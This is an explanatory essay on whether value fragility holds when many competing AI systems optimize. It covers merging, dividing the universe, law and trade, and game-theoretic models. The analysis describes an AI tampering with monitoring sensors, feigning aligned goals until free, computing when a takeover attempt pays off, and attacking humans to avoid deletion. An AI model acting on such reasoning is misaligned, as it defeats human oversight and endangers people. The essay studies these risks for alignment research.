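# Value fragility when optimization is distributed across many competing AI systems

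## The claim that value is fragile, and how many competing systems change it

Value fragility is the claim that a future intensely optimized for slightly wrong values would be worth very little when judged by the right ones. It comes from AI alignment research, which studies how to make artificial intelligence pursue what people want, and has long been one of the main reasons for pessimism in that field. If the claim is true, the designers of a very powerful AI system cannot settle for goals that roughly resemble ours, because the outcome would be about as bad as if the goals were simply wrong.

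The people who first argued that value is fragile mostly imagined a single machine so far ahead of everything else that its goals would settle the future. It is at least as natural to imagine many AI systems, built by different firms and states for different purposes, working alongside and against one another under laws and in markets, with none of them in charge. Some people expect that these systems would hold each other back and that small errors would matter less. Others worry that many moderate systems, each pursuing an imperfect measure of what people want, might erode what people value without any one of them doing anything dramatic.

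### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known statement of the claim is *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, along with what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals. He supports this with thought experiments, each about a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks one.

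Yudkowsky imagines a mind without boredom, which finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind keeps every feeling that people enjoy, but not the idea that those feelings ought to be about something. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. In a third case, an AI system makes real discoveries, but no one is there to enjoy them, because the system is not conscious and its designers never gave it any reason to value experience. Yudkowsky admits he does not quite know whether such a system is possible. He writes, "A single blow and all value shatters," but adds that only some blows do this. A companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss, even singly, would destroy most of the future's expected value.

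Yudkowsky thinks a successful future would be full of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods, which is his answer to the objection that it is parochial to expect the galaxy to suit us. But a liking for variety and strangeness is itself a human value. A paperclip maximizer, the field's stock example of a machine whose only goal is to make more paperclips, has no such liking and no reason to acquire one.

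A better objection is that boredom evolved because it is useful, so minds with it would outcompete minds without it. Yudkowsky replies that exploration has to be traded off against exploitation. An agent that maximizes some quantity best serves its goal by trying new things only while the expected gain from further search outweighs the resources it uses, and then repeating the best option it has found. Human boredom, by contrast, involves wanting a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as a quirk of our evolution that most possible maximizers would lack.

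This reply also shows why the claim concerns intense optimization. A man who happily eats the same lunch every day lacks some of the usual taste for novelty, but this causes no catastrophe. The danger arises when a mind with that gap can arrange everything and searches for the arrangement that scores highest. Anything its goal omits then tends to get no resources, because they could go to something the goal includes. The post gives vivid cases and a conclusion but leaves out much of the reasoning needed to judge the argument. Yudkowsky says that the argument relies on three quarters of what he had written on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which he does not try to summarise.

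### What more power does to a flawed goal

A thermostat illustrates the mechanism. The people in a house want to be comfortable, but the thermostat measures only the temperature at one spot on one wall. That reading is a decent proxy for comfort. A proxy is something measurable or learned that a system pursues in place of what people value.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a series of increasingly capable thermostats ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). The simplest switches the heating on and off, and a cleverer one also opens and closes the windows. One far along the series upgrades the house, pays for research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. These thermostats share a goal but differ in optimization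 power, which is how strongly a system can push the world towards the states its goal ranks highest.

When optimization is weak, adding power steadies the reading and makes the house more comfortable. A more powerful system might seal the windows because fresh air disturbs the reading, and treat an occupant who likes to open one in the morning as a source of error. This is overoptimization, which means pursuing a proxy past the point where further gains on it reduce what it stood for. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. As optimization power increased, comfort would rise and then fall, even though the goal stayed the same.

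Grace herself describes the series to make a hopeful point. If systems near the far end are hard to use without damage, buyers have a reason to prefer systems well short of it. She concedes that the market would probably still settle further along the series than is good for society, since part of the damage falls on people other than the buyer.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* gives the general argument using two scoring rules, the true measure of value, U, and a slightly wrong one, U′. Among the options that a weak system can reach, U and U′ are correlated, so a high U′ is evidence of a high U. A powerful system searches a vastly larger set of options, over which the correlation may break down. If it does, knowing that an option has the highest U′ gives no information about its U, and the best guess for its U is the average over all the options. Most people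 don't value the average arrangement of matter and energy, so they probably wouldn't value the winning option either. This problem is called extremal Goodhart. Carlsmith does not treat the argument as a proof. It leaves open when and why the correlation breaks down, which formal models of flawed goals can help explain.

### Is a small error really fatal?

Grace has doubted the claim for some time. In an earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, she described the traditional case for pessimism as the view that the future we want is hard to describe, and that most futures that fit a slightly wrong description are worthless. Her 2022 essay explains where she thinks this view is wrong.

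She objects mainly to Yudkowsky's thought experiments, each of which sets an entire component of human value to zero. Value may not survive that, but this implies little about the smaller disturbances one would expect from a system that has learned from a great deal of data. She observes that human faces are "fragile" in the same way, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet image generators don't leave out noses, as children do when they draw from memory. Leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, which a person might make when writing down human values from memory. She guesses that this seemed closer to the plan in 2009. She also asks what a fatal near miss would look like, and whether it would be a slightly different concept of justice or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy.

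Yudkowsky has sometimes claimed more than his examples show. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if one began to mutate an exact 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value that an AI system created from it would fall rapidly. This claim does concern small changes, but it is an assertion and doesn't provide the concrete case Grace asked for.

Grace also argues that two humans would probably value somewhat different things even after long reflection, and that one human might reach different values depending on how the reflection went. She concludes that human values fill a region, and that an AI system whose values fell inside it would give us a future no worse in expectation than one that other people chose. She describes a larger region around this one, containing the values that incentives can keep in line with ordinary human interests. Quite wicked people, for example, mostly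 behave acceptably because it is in their interest. She thinks this outer region probably shrinks as agents become more capable, though it does not vanish.

Grace concludes that the question is quantitative and depends on *d*, the distance between a trained system's goals and human goals. Nobody will reduce *d* to zero, and how small it has to be is unknown. Training uses only finitely many examples, which increases *d*. Training might also produce a system that understands its situation and feigns the right goals until it is free to pursue others, in which case *d* could be any size. If developers can avoid that, Grace thinks *d* may well be very small.

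Differences between humans pose a problem for the fragility claim in its fully general form. Carlsmith notes that the extremal Goodhart argument doesn't limit which differences in values it covers, so it should apply between one human and another. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect moment, or with bliss inside a machine that simulates experience. By Yudkowsky's standards, their ideal futures are close to worthless. One possible reply is that humans would converge if they reflected properly, but Carlsmith calls that a strong and convenient hypothesis that no one has yet defended. He expects that a great many people, if given control of the whole future, would do far better than paperclips. If he is right, either humans are unusually alike in the respects that matter, or small differences in values do less harm than the general argument implies.

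Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein wrote the most useful answer to Grace. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree with her about one sense of "small". Suppose U′ never differs from U by more than some amount ε, in any state of the world whatever. Let s* be the truly best state and s′ the state that U′ ranks highest. Then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε.

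The first and last steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because s′ maximizes U′. So a system that perfectly maximizes the wrong function still loses at most 2ε, however powerful it is. If all errors were bounded in this way, value would not be fragile.

Jenner and Treutlein worry about a different kind of error. A learned goal may be almost exactly right in every situation that people can easily understand but badly wrong in a few others. Their example is an AI system that tampers with all the sensors people use to monitor it, so that everything falsely appears fine. A reward function fitted to human judgments may give this outcome the highest score, because the people judging would see only the sensors' output. The error is tiny when averaged over ordinary cases, but a powerful search for high reward selects the cases where it is large. They add that disagreements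 between humans are seldom like this, since presumably everyone would object to the tampering if they knew about it.

The same distinction undermines much of the comparison with faces. An image generator samples, which means it produces new pictures that resemble its training data and so stays where the data are plentiful. Maximizing is different, because searching for the image that a learned face-recognition program scores highest produces something that is not a face. A system meant to outperform every human has no examples of such performance to imitate. The obvious way to build one is to search for whatever a learned evaluator rates highest, which is the same procedure that fails with faces.

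The reply seems right about faces, but it does not restore the original claim. It shows only that a learned goal is dangerous if it has large errors somewhere and a system can search hard enough to reach them. Grace's evidence still applies to systems that mostly imitate. Her observation about incentives also holds, and it is directly relevant to a world of many systems, where a system's surroundings may determine how far it can search.

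### From one system to many

Fragility is best thought of as how much the value of the outcome changes when someone's goals change slightly and the rest of the world, including everyone else who has power, stays the same. Two people may therefore agree about exactly what is wrong with an AI system's goals and still disagree about whether the flaw is fatal, because one imagines the system in sole control of the galaxy and the other imagines it inside a company with competitors and an auditor.

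A single dominant agent shapes a unipolar world, while several agents hold lasting power in a multipolar one. A draft paper, *The polarity problem*, suggests that multipolar scenarios tend to be safer for humanity when the AI systems are strategic and seek power. That safety would not guarantee a valuable future, because a standoff between AI systems could prevent a sudden seizure of power and still lead, over time, to a future that hardly anyone would want.

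Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, describes a version of the fragility claim for many agents, called multipolar value fragility. It applies to any agent A and a large set of other agents whose values all differ at least slightly from A's, even "on reflection" (after each has thought its values through and made them consistent). The claim is that, by default, a future which those other agents intensely optimize will be worth very little to A.

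The important condition is that nobody with power has exactly A's values. Two common reasons for optimism ignore it. One is that among so many powerful agents, somebody is bound to want what A wants. The other is that A might keep a little property and do as A likes with it. Either could be a good reason for hope, but neither is evidence against the claim, which concerns a world where A's values have no share of the power. The hard question is whether a balance of power among agents who don't share A's values is any better for A than rule by one such agent. Carlsmith's own analysis of divided power leaves this open. He reports that people often feel the balance must be better, but that he has not yet seen a very strong account of why.

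Some values are exempt from the start. A person who merely wants at least one paperclip to exist will be delighted with the paperclip maximizer's universe. Someone who cares above all that there be no suffering may find a universe of rocks quite tolerable. For people who want a good deal more than that, the effect of having many systems turns on three questions:

1. Does one system's error still decide the outcome?
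2. Do different systems' errors cancel?
3. Does competition impose a target of its own?

When one agent dominates, its mistakes affect the world unchecked. An agent that is one of many faces outside checks from rival systems, customers, courts, regulators, and people who can refuse or reverse its actions. For example, an overambitious thermostat would run up an electricity bill, and its owner could unplug it before it built a mining empire. If checks reliably stopped every system from gaining power before the extra power became harmful, getting its values exactly right would matter much less. It is doubtful whether checks can do this when the systems are more capable than the people and institutions checking them.

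Apart from restraint, another hope is that the systems' errors might cancel. If one thermostat reads two degrees high and another two degrees low, their average is correct. Likewise, let u be what a user wants, and let u₁, u₂, …, uₙ be the goals of the available AI systems. Market alignment is the condition that some weighted average w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, is close to u even though no single uᵢ is. This can fail if many systems make a mistake about human values in the same direction, which is called a shared error. Similarly, if a thousand thermostats had the same faulty sensor, their average would be no more accurate than a single reading. The doctored sensors of Jenner and Treutlein suggest one possible source of shared error, since any system that learns from human approval is liable to confuse what looks good with what is good. Even if a good average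 exists, some process, such as users choosing among rival systems, has to make the outcome follow it.

Competition may also steer the future towards something that no system and no person values. Systems that win customers, money or computing power spread, and systems that forgo these for something better lose ground, whatever their goals are. While the customers are human, this works partly in our favour, because it rewards giving people what they want, at least as far as they can judge it. But, as in Yudkowsky's answer about boredom, competition would preserve only as much curiosity as helps systems compete. It would likewise preserve the human role in running things only as far as that role helps them compete. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. It could happen even if every system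 were effectively checked by its rivals and no single goal were very far wrong, if at each step the cheaper or faster arrangement involved fewer people.

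## The argument that many flawed optimizers are no better than one

People who expect a world of many AI systems to go badly tend to run several claims together. Carlsmith, in his essay on value fragility and takeover, pulls them apart. Put back in order, they make an argument about some person A:

1. Even after reflection, every powerful agent's values differ at least slightly from A's.
2. Each agent ends up pursuing some settled value system.
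3. With mature technology, each pursues it with extreme intensity.
4. Pursuit of that kind leaves very little that A values, however slight the difference.
5. The result is the same when many agents do this at once.

Carlsmith separates the effects of reflection from fragility. People and AI systems with very different starting points might reach the same values if they thought hard enough, even if slightly different values would lead to a disastrous future. Or reflection might leave their values slightly different, and the differences might do little harm. The pessimist needs values to remain different after reflection and small differences to be harmful. Whether the agents reflect successfully matters less, because an AI system that fills space with paperclips leaves everyone else with paperclips, even if it made a mistake by its own standards and would have chosen staples on reflection.

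Carlsmith is more doubtful about extreme intensity, which is usually said to follow from intelligence alone because a superintelligence would push any goal as far as it can. He points out that the paperclip maximizer example assumes a machine that has one goal, always wants more resources, and cares about the distant future as much as about today. Another system might get 99 percent of what it wants from a small amount of matter and need the galaxies only for the last 1 percent. It might also follow rules about how to act, regardless of the outcome.

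A paperclip maximizer's values also differ greatly from human values, so even one that optimized weakly would leave almost nothing A wants. A fairer test is a system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of all three. Carlsmith finds it much less clear how hard such a system would have to optimize, and in what settings, before its behaviour diverged radically from that of a system with the right ideas. He thinks the optimization would have to be extreme to some degree, but leaves open how much.

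Carlsmith describes two ways to defend the remaining claim, that the number of agents makes no difference. Either the agents would combine into one, or they would split the universe and each would ruin its own part.

### Merging into one agent

Carlsmith uses the term "multipolar-unipolar equivalence" for the idea that many agents with slightly wrong values would produce the same kind of future as one such agent. He quotes Yudkowsky's version: "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent." If that is right, rivalry among AI systems is temporary, and the argument about a single optimizer applies unchanged.

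The idea goes back at least to Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a mailing-list post that compares two AI systems with two corporations that want to cooperate. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when one knows something the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of this but brings agency costs, the losses that arise when managers don't serve a firm's owners. Dai suggested that merging might suit AI systems much better than corporations, because two AI systems could create a third to replace them both.

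The simplest merger replaces two agents with one that maximizes λu₁ + (1 − λ)u₂. Here u₁ and u₂ are the original agents' utility functions, which score outcomes by how much each agent values them, and the weight λ, between 0 and 1, reflects their bargaining power. An outcome is efficient if neither agent could do better without the other doing worse. By a standard result, if the agents can choose between outcomes by lottery, every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Agents that agree on an efficient plan will therefore act as if they had merged, whether or not they build a successor.

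John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, show how the pursuit of such gains could push a group towards a single goal. Two friends share a pizza, and from time to time they get a chance to swap it for one with another topping. They swap only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities are as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
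| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose John and David choose pizza toppings together, and each can veto a switch. John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before any offers to switch arrive, they sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before but sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which benefits both. If both give up their vetoes entirely, the pair ranks all the toppings in a single order and behaves like one agent. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any group with gaps of this kind in its preferences has a reason to close them.

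Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him otherwise. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives a simple example. Under one offer, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. Under another, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, so the market takes neither. If they accepted both offers and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would end up one pepper richer. Soares expects clever traders to find such deals. He grants that their utility functions alone don't settle how to split the gains, so they also need some shared idea of what is fair. He also accepts that many existing systems, including financial markets, miss gains that better traders would take.

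Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch. It assumes that the friends expect the same offers, and that they ignore the future when they swap pizzas even though they considered it when they signed the contract. Bargaining might also break down. A comment on *Why Not Subagents?* objects that the friends lose out only because they follow a short-sighted veto rule. If another rule avoided the loss, they would not need to merge.

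The argument so far concerns what very capable agents would have reason to do. Whether they could do it depends on promises that each side can check and neither can break. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) surveys ways advanced AI systems might bind themselves and describes practical problems with these methods. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) raises the more basic difficulty that future systems may have no explicit utility functions to combine. It compares AI systems reading each other's code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Rival owners would also have good reason to hide from one another how their systems work.

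Dai is more confident. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he argues that AI systems able to merge would not need laws among themselves, and that this ability would probably be an important competitive advantage. A system that lets humans switch it off or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so if Dai is right, competition would work against the systems that people can still correct.

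A merger also has to benefit both sides. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of deep ecologists, who value wild nature for its own sake, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If the two sides fight for control, each can expect a value of 50. If the animal welfarists instead pick the methods that least offend the deep ecologists, each side gets 60 for certain. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples have no such overlap, because a gram of steel can become only one or the other. The best possible bargain is to split the steel without a fight, which is in effect what a merged agent that wanted both would do.

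Even an excellent bargain serves only the parties to it. Somebody who cared mainly about cathedrals would benefit from the deal between ecologists and welfarists only by luck. If the original goals' errors cancelled out, the merged goal might be closer to A's values than any of them were, but the case for merging gives no reason to expect this.

Carlsmith says that claims of this sort need their own evidence, especially as predictions about what would actually happen. They seem to need a lot of it. The argument gives a reason for ideal agents to merge, but it doesn't establish how good real agents must be at making and keeping promises before they would merge. If a few large blocs formed but couldn't trust each other enough to merge, the world would still be multipolar.

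### Dividing up the universe

Dividing power among many optimizers requires much less trust than giving it all to one. Carlsmith imagines a universe divided among a paperclip maximizer, a staple maximizer, a thumbtack maximizer and so on, each optimizing its own portion as intensely as a single ruler would optimize the whole. For someone who finds every kind of office supply worthless, this mixture is no better than paperclips alone.

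The reasoning is easy to make exact. Let agent i control a share sᵢ of all resources, and let vᵢ be the value that A would put on a universe which i had optimized alone. If value simply adds up across regions, A's value for the divided universe is

V = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ,

where the shares sum to one. This is an average, and extra agents can't lift an average above its largest term. It also equals what A would expect from a lottery that gave agent i the whole universe with probability sᵢ. On these assumptions, dividing power makes the outcome less of a gamble but no better in expectation.

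The value of the whole may not be a simple sum of the value of each agent's share. Someone who likes variety might prefer the mixture to a monoculture, though Carlsmith wonders by how much. Someone who would be content with one well-run galaxy should greatly prefer a decent agent holding a hundredth of the universe to a one-in-a-hundred chance of a decent agent ruling all of it. But this helps only if at least one of the agents would use its share decently, and the fragility claim rules that out for any agent whose values differ from A's and who optimizes hard enough.

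The division picture depends on agents always wanting more. If each were satisfied with a few star systems, much of the universe would remain unclaimed. But one insatiable agent among a thousand contented ones could take whatever the others left. Carlsmith notes that the most resource-hungry part of an AI system's values will eventually account for most of what the system uses, and the same presumably holds for a population of agents.

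The argument also assumes that the agents leave one another alone. If they interact, the outcome could be better or worse than it suggests. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future, describes "hybrid goods", which serve two value systems with the same resources. If one party cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might build a society whose members have plenty of both. Such goods are unlikely when each party wants as much as possible of something very specific. Similar values don't necessarily help. Two people who agree on the importance of worship but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. For the same reason, AI systems with values close to human ones might be disappointing trading partners for humans.

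Threats could make things worse. Someone who doesn't care about animals can extort resources from someone who does by threatening to mistreat them. Forethought argues that if agents spent even a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats, then on moral views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, most of the value of the future could be lost. A universe of office supplies has no value to A, but if some powerful agent hated the same things that A hates, its rivals would have a reason to threaten to produce them, and the result could have negative value to A.

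Division is still the stronger of Carlsmith's two routes. It works without any technique for merging minds, and if the agents are as single-minded as the pessimist assumes, they have little reason to do anything else. Its weakest assumption is that a lasting balance of power would leave each agent in control of its own separate territory, which Carlsmith doubts we should take for granted.

### Why divided power might still help

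Carlsmith considers several reasons why a balance of power might still be better for A. One is that rivals might keep each agent from reaching its extreme. If most of the damage happens as an agent goes from 90 percent to 99.9999 percent of the utility it could possibly get, rivals that held it below 90 percent would prevent most of the damage. But Carlsmith has trouble thinking of a convincing concrete example. He adds that "the most utility you can get" always depended on the options available, whether or not an agent has rivals.

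His reply is fair but overlooks which options the rivals take away. Rivals block the options that hurt them. A staple maximizer will fight for its steel but do nothing to protect a rainforest that neither side can use. If rivals instead blocked exactly the options on which an agent's goal and A's values diverge, the agent could safely maximize over the rest. Laws and property rights might do more for A if they covered A and not only the agents strong enough to write them.

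Interaction itself might also do some good. Agents in a shared world "rub up against each other", as Carlsmith puts it, and this may produce something healthier than a collection of separate domains. He can't see why it would make the future better for A in particular, but he thinks the intuition deserves more work, since a theory built from isolated rational agents may miss something about ecosystems and collective intelligence.

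At least two mechanisms could plausibly fill the gap. Almost any agent would like its neighbours to be honest and cooperative, so each has a reason to reward these traits in the others, and people value them too. A group with many viewpoints is also less likely than one mind to overlook something important. Both mechanisms are limited, though. Agents reward cooperation from those who have something to offer. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky as expecting that AI systems might live in comparative harmony with one another but exclude humans, who would have basically nothing to trade and no means of defence. Forethought makes a related point about knowledge, feats of engineering and other goods that help with nearly any goal. Agents that produce such goods only as a means will probably produce much less than someone who valued them for their own sake would want, just as someone who buys books in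 order to be well read will own far fewer than a collector who wants as many as possible.

The claim does not cover the remaining hope, that one of the agents will want exactly what A wants. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely even among many agents with complicated values. If it did happen, the outcome would depend largely on trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human utopia and a few want as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies we can reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought considers such bargains the most likely way to reach a future close to the best possible.

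The bargain works because most of the parties are easy to satisfy. It would help a minority far less if the other agents also had unlimited appetites. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with unlimited appetites as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the relevant kind, altruists would have about a hundredth of the bargaining power among those competing for the distant galaxies.

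Carlsmith asks people who share these hopes to spell out their case. He doesn't claim to have refuted any of the hopes, and he hasn't established that agents would merge or divide the universe. So the premise that the number of optimizers makes no difference is undefended as a general rule, though nobody has shown that it is false.

### Fragility as a motive for taking over

Carlsmith also considers the reverse case, how an AI system would value a future run by people rather than how people would value one run by AI systems. If values are fragile in both directions, a paperclip maximizer should find human flourishing about as worthless as we find paperclips.

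To see when this matters, let T be the value that an AI system puts on the world after a successful takeover, F the value it puts on a failed attempt, and N the value it puts on the best peaceful alternative. If it succeeds with probability p, and has no qualms about the means, it gains by trying when

pT + (1 − p)F > N.

If takeover is so easy that p is close to 1, fragility hardly matters. A system that valued the human-run world at 99 percent of its ideal would still gain the last 1 percent by seizing power. Carlsmith thinks the same reasoning could apply even to a very virtuous system, unless its virtues included a firm objection to taking over.

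When takeover is hard, the value of the peaceful alternative becomes important. If T = 1 and F = 0, the system gains by trying whenever p is greater than N. With a one in five chance of success, it would leave a human-run world alone if it valued that world at 0.99, but would attempt takeover if it valued it at 0.01. Fragility, if true, moves N towards 0.01. This could make relations between humans and AI systems hostile long before any system was strong enough to be confident of winning.

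Having many AI systems changes this calculation, because a system that needed nine equal partners would get only a tenth of the universe. If the other nine tenths were worthless to it, T would fall from 1 to 0.1, and with N at 0.01 the system would need a 10 percent chance of success, instead of 1 percent, to justify the attempt. With more than a hundred partners, the attempt wouldn't be worth making even if success were certain. Carlsmith makes the basic point that each partner's share would be smaller. Partners would also add strength, so p would rise as T fell, and it is hard to say in general which effect would be larger. But each partner would also have to trust the others to hand over its share afterwards, which makes commitment as serious a problem for a conspiracy as it was for a merger.

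Power in a human-run world would probably be divided too, so an AI system would have grounds to think that world worthless only if value fragility held under divided power as well as under a single ruler. People can also deliberately increase the number of parties that share power. Carlsmith suggests that humans credibly commit to sharing some power with AI systems, or to giving some weight to how things go for them, so that a peaceful future looks at least acceptable to those systems. Humans would have to give up the least to satisfy systems that need few resources.

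Some AI systems might not make the calculation. A system that cares about finishing its assigned task or following instructions has reasons not to seek power that don't depend on what humans do with the galaxies. Carlsmith later argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that safety depends mainly on motives to reject rogue actions, and that these need not closely resemble human motives or rest on caring about the same long-term outcomes as we do. If so, a system with slightly wrong values could be safe to live alongside even if it would be a terrible ruler.

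### The same argument among humans

If fragility applies between one human and another, as the extremal Goodhart argument implies, then almost anyone with unlimited power would create a world that other people would find close to worthless. "An even deeper atheism", by Carlsmith, gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two may agree about most practical questions, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and end up on opposite sides of it. Even classical utilitarians might split, on reflection, into camps with slightly different ideas of perfect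 pleasure, and each camp's ideal universe could then be close to worthless to the others.

By this argument, a person's own future self is no safer, because people's values change a little when they read a book, fall in love or have indigestion. Someone who fully accepted the argument would have to conclude that only they, as they are at this moment, should rule the universe. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith uses the conclusion to show that either part of the reasoning is wrong or some further fact about humans weakens it.

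Carlsmith also draws a more practical lesson from the fact that people have never shared a single utility function and their societies don't depend on one. Those societies work partly because nobody has to find out what anyone else would do as absolute ruler. On this view, alignment looks less like a problem about values and more like one about the balance of power. But he warns against taking much comfort from this, because advanced AI might upset the balance and because goodness still needs enough power behind it to survive.

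A reader's reply to Carlsmith extends the comparison to population growth. If adding powerful agents with different values always makes things worse for you, then population growth must too, because every new person dilutes your share of power. Yet few people would expect to be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The reader sees no reason why adding many AI systems of roughly human ability should be different, so long as they aren't warlike and don't form a natural coalition against humans.

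This is a good objection to the idea that differing values are enough for disaster, but it applies less to intense optimization. New people make the rest of us richer largely because we need things from each other, and none of them can rebuild the world to suit themselves. Almost everyone also keeps at least a little power over their own life, whereas the pessimistic claim concerns a future in which A's values have no power.

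Forethought gives three further reasons not to read too much into today's agreement. First, people with different ideals all want health, wealth and freedom, because these help with nearly any goal. The agreement might end once everyone had plenty of them and could turn to what they wanted for its own sake. Second, people have reasons to conform. For example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Third, people have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more.

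Forethought finds the common view that humans would converge on one another's values if they reflected under good conditions, while AI systems would not, less plausible than it looks. Shared human preferences seem too vague to settle, for example, exactly which experiences are best. If something about the world or the arguments led people to the same precise answer, it might well lead AI systems there too. If nothing did, humans would still disagree with one another as well as with AI systems.

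## The argument that law, trade and rival power make exact values matter less

People who disagree about the ideal universe can live as neighbours, mostly because the law stops them from taking each other's property. The economist Robin Hanson thinks law could do the same for humans living among far more capable machines. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes the main passage of his blog post of the same name, which compares that future to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need neighbours who will respect their property, and they can live well among people whose religion or politics they find absurd.

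Hanson adds the condition that the robots must keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with us. This would give them a stake in our rights, because a robot that helped seize human land would make its own land less safe. Under that condition, Hanson expects our "retirement income" to buy us a comfortable though not central place in whatever strange world the robots build. His argument is compatible with value fragility, since the robots might fill their own land with things we would find worthless, so long as they left ours alone.

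An obvious reply is that an agent that wants your good is worth far more to you than one that only trades with you. You benefit from buying things from the world economy, but you would benefit much more if everyone in it wanted above all to please you. The shared values have to include concern for your good, though. Two people who each care only about their own comfort have the same values in one sense, but neither has any reason to help the other.

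But most people couldn't tell whether they had such an agent. The more capable a system is, the harder it is to predict what it would do with a given set of values, and so the harder it is to infer its values from its behavior. Compliance with rules is easier to check. An inspector can find out whether a factory empties its waste into a river, but not whether the managers care enough about the river. A system's developer may be able to work on its values directly, while everyone else must trust the developer or watch how the system behaves. Values therefore matter most if one system soon controls everything. If many parties still have a say, most of them will want rules, provided somebody can enforce them.

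Hanson expects AI systems to think and act roughly as humans do, because people will design them to fit into human jobs. He also expects legal and social incentives to restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI systems trained for human jobs will have human values. He also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws protecting humans would still bind AI systems once they held most of the capacity to use force.

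Hanson also argues that human values would drift far even without AI, so our descendants might want things we would hate. Carlsmith replies that, if so, people who care about the future have a reason to seek more control over it, though he shares some of Hanson's discomfort with that conclusion.

Countries that welcome retirees have two reasons not to rob them. Other retirees would stop coming, and local property owners would worry that their own property might be taken next. The first reason doesn't apply to humanity as a whole, because there is no other humanity to scare away. The second applies only as long as Hanson's condition holds. Law can protect humans from stronger machines only if those machines would lose something by breaking it.

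### A game between humans and AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to ask what that something might be. They consider moderately powerful AI systems that can anticipate how others will respond and whose goals conflict at least partly with ours. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a fight.

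An AI system's goals don't have to be very wrong to cause conflict. If a system's goals overlap 40 percent with those of the company that owns it, the company would prefer a system with 80 percent overlap, so it has a reason to delete or retrain the first. The system has a reason to resist, because it can't pursue any goal once deleted. Current law treats the system as the company's property, so the police and the courts would side with the company. The system would then have a reason to disable everyone who might help the company, and each side would want its attack to be final, because an opponent that survived could retaliate.

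Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs, with the AI system's first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans attack, the system gets 1000 by attacking and nothing by leaving them alone. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by leaving them alone. It does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 1000 each, although they would each get 3000 if they left each other alone.

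The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for this result. They are based on the assumptions that a winner gains the loser's resources, that war destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, and that striking is better than being struck. Salib and Goldstein grant that other games could describe the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

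Threatening the system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion. A more promising idea is to give it a right not to be deleted while still letting its owner make it work. Salib and Goldstein model this as a transfer of 1500 from humans to the system when humans exploit it and it obeys, which leaves the system with 1500 and humans with 3500. The system now does better by obeying than by fighting back, and humans still do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone.

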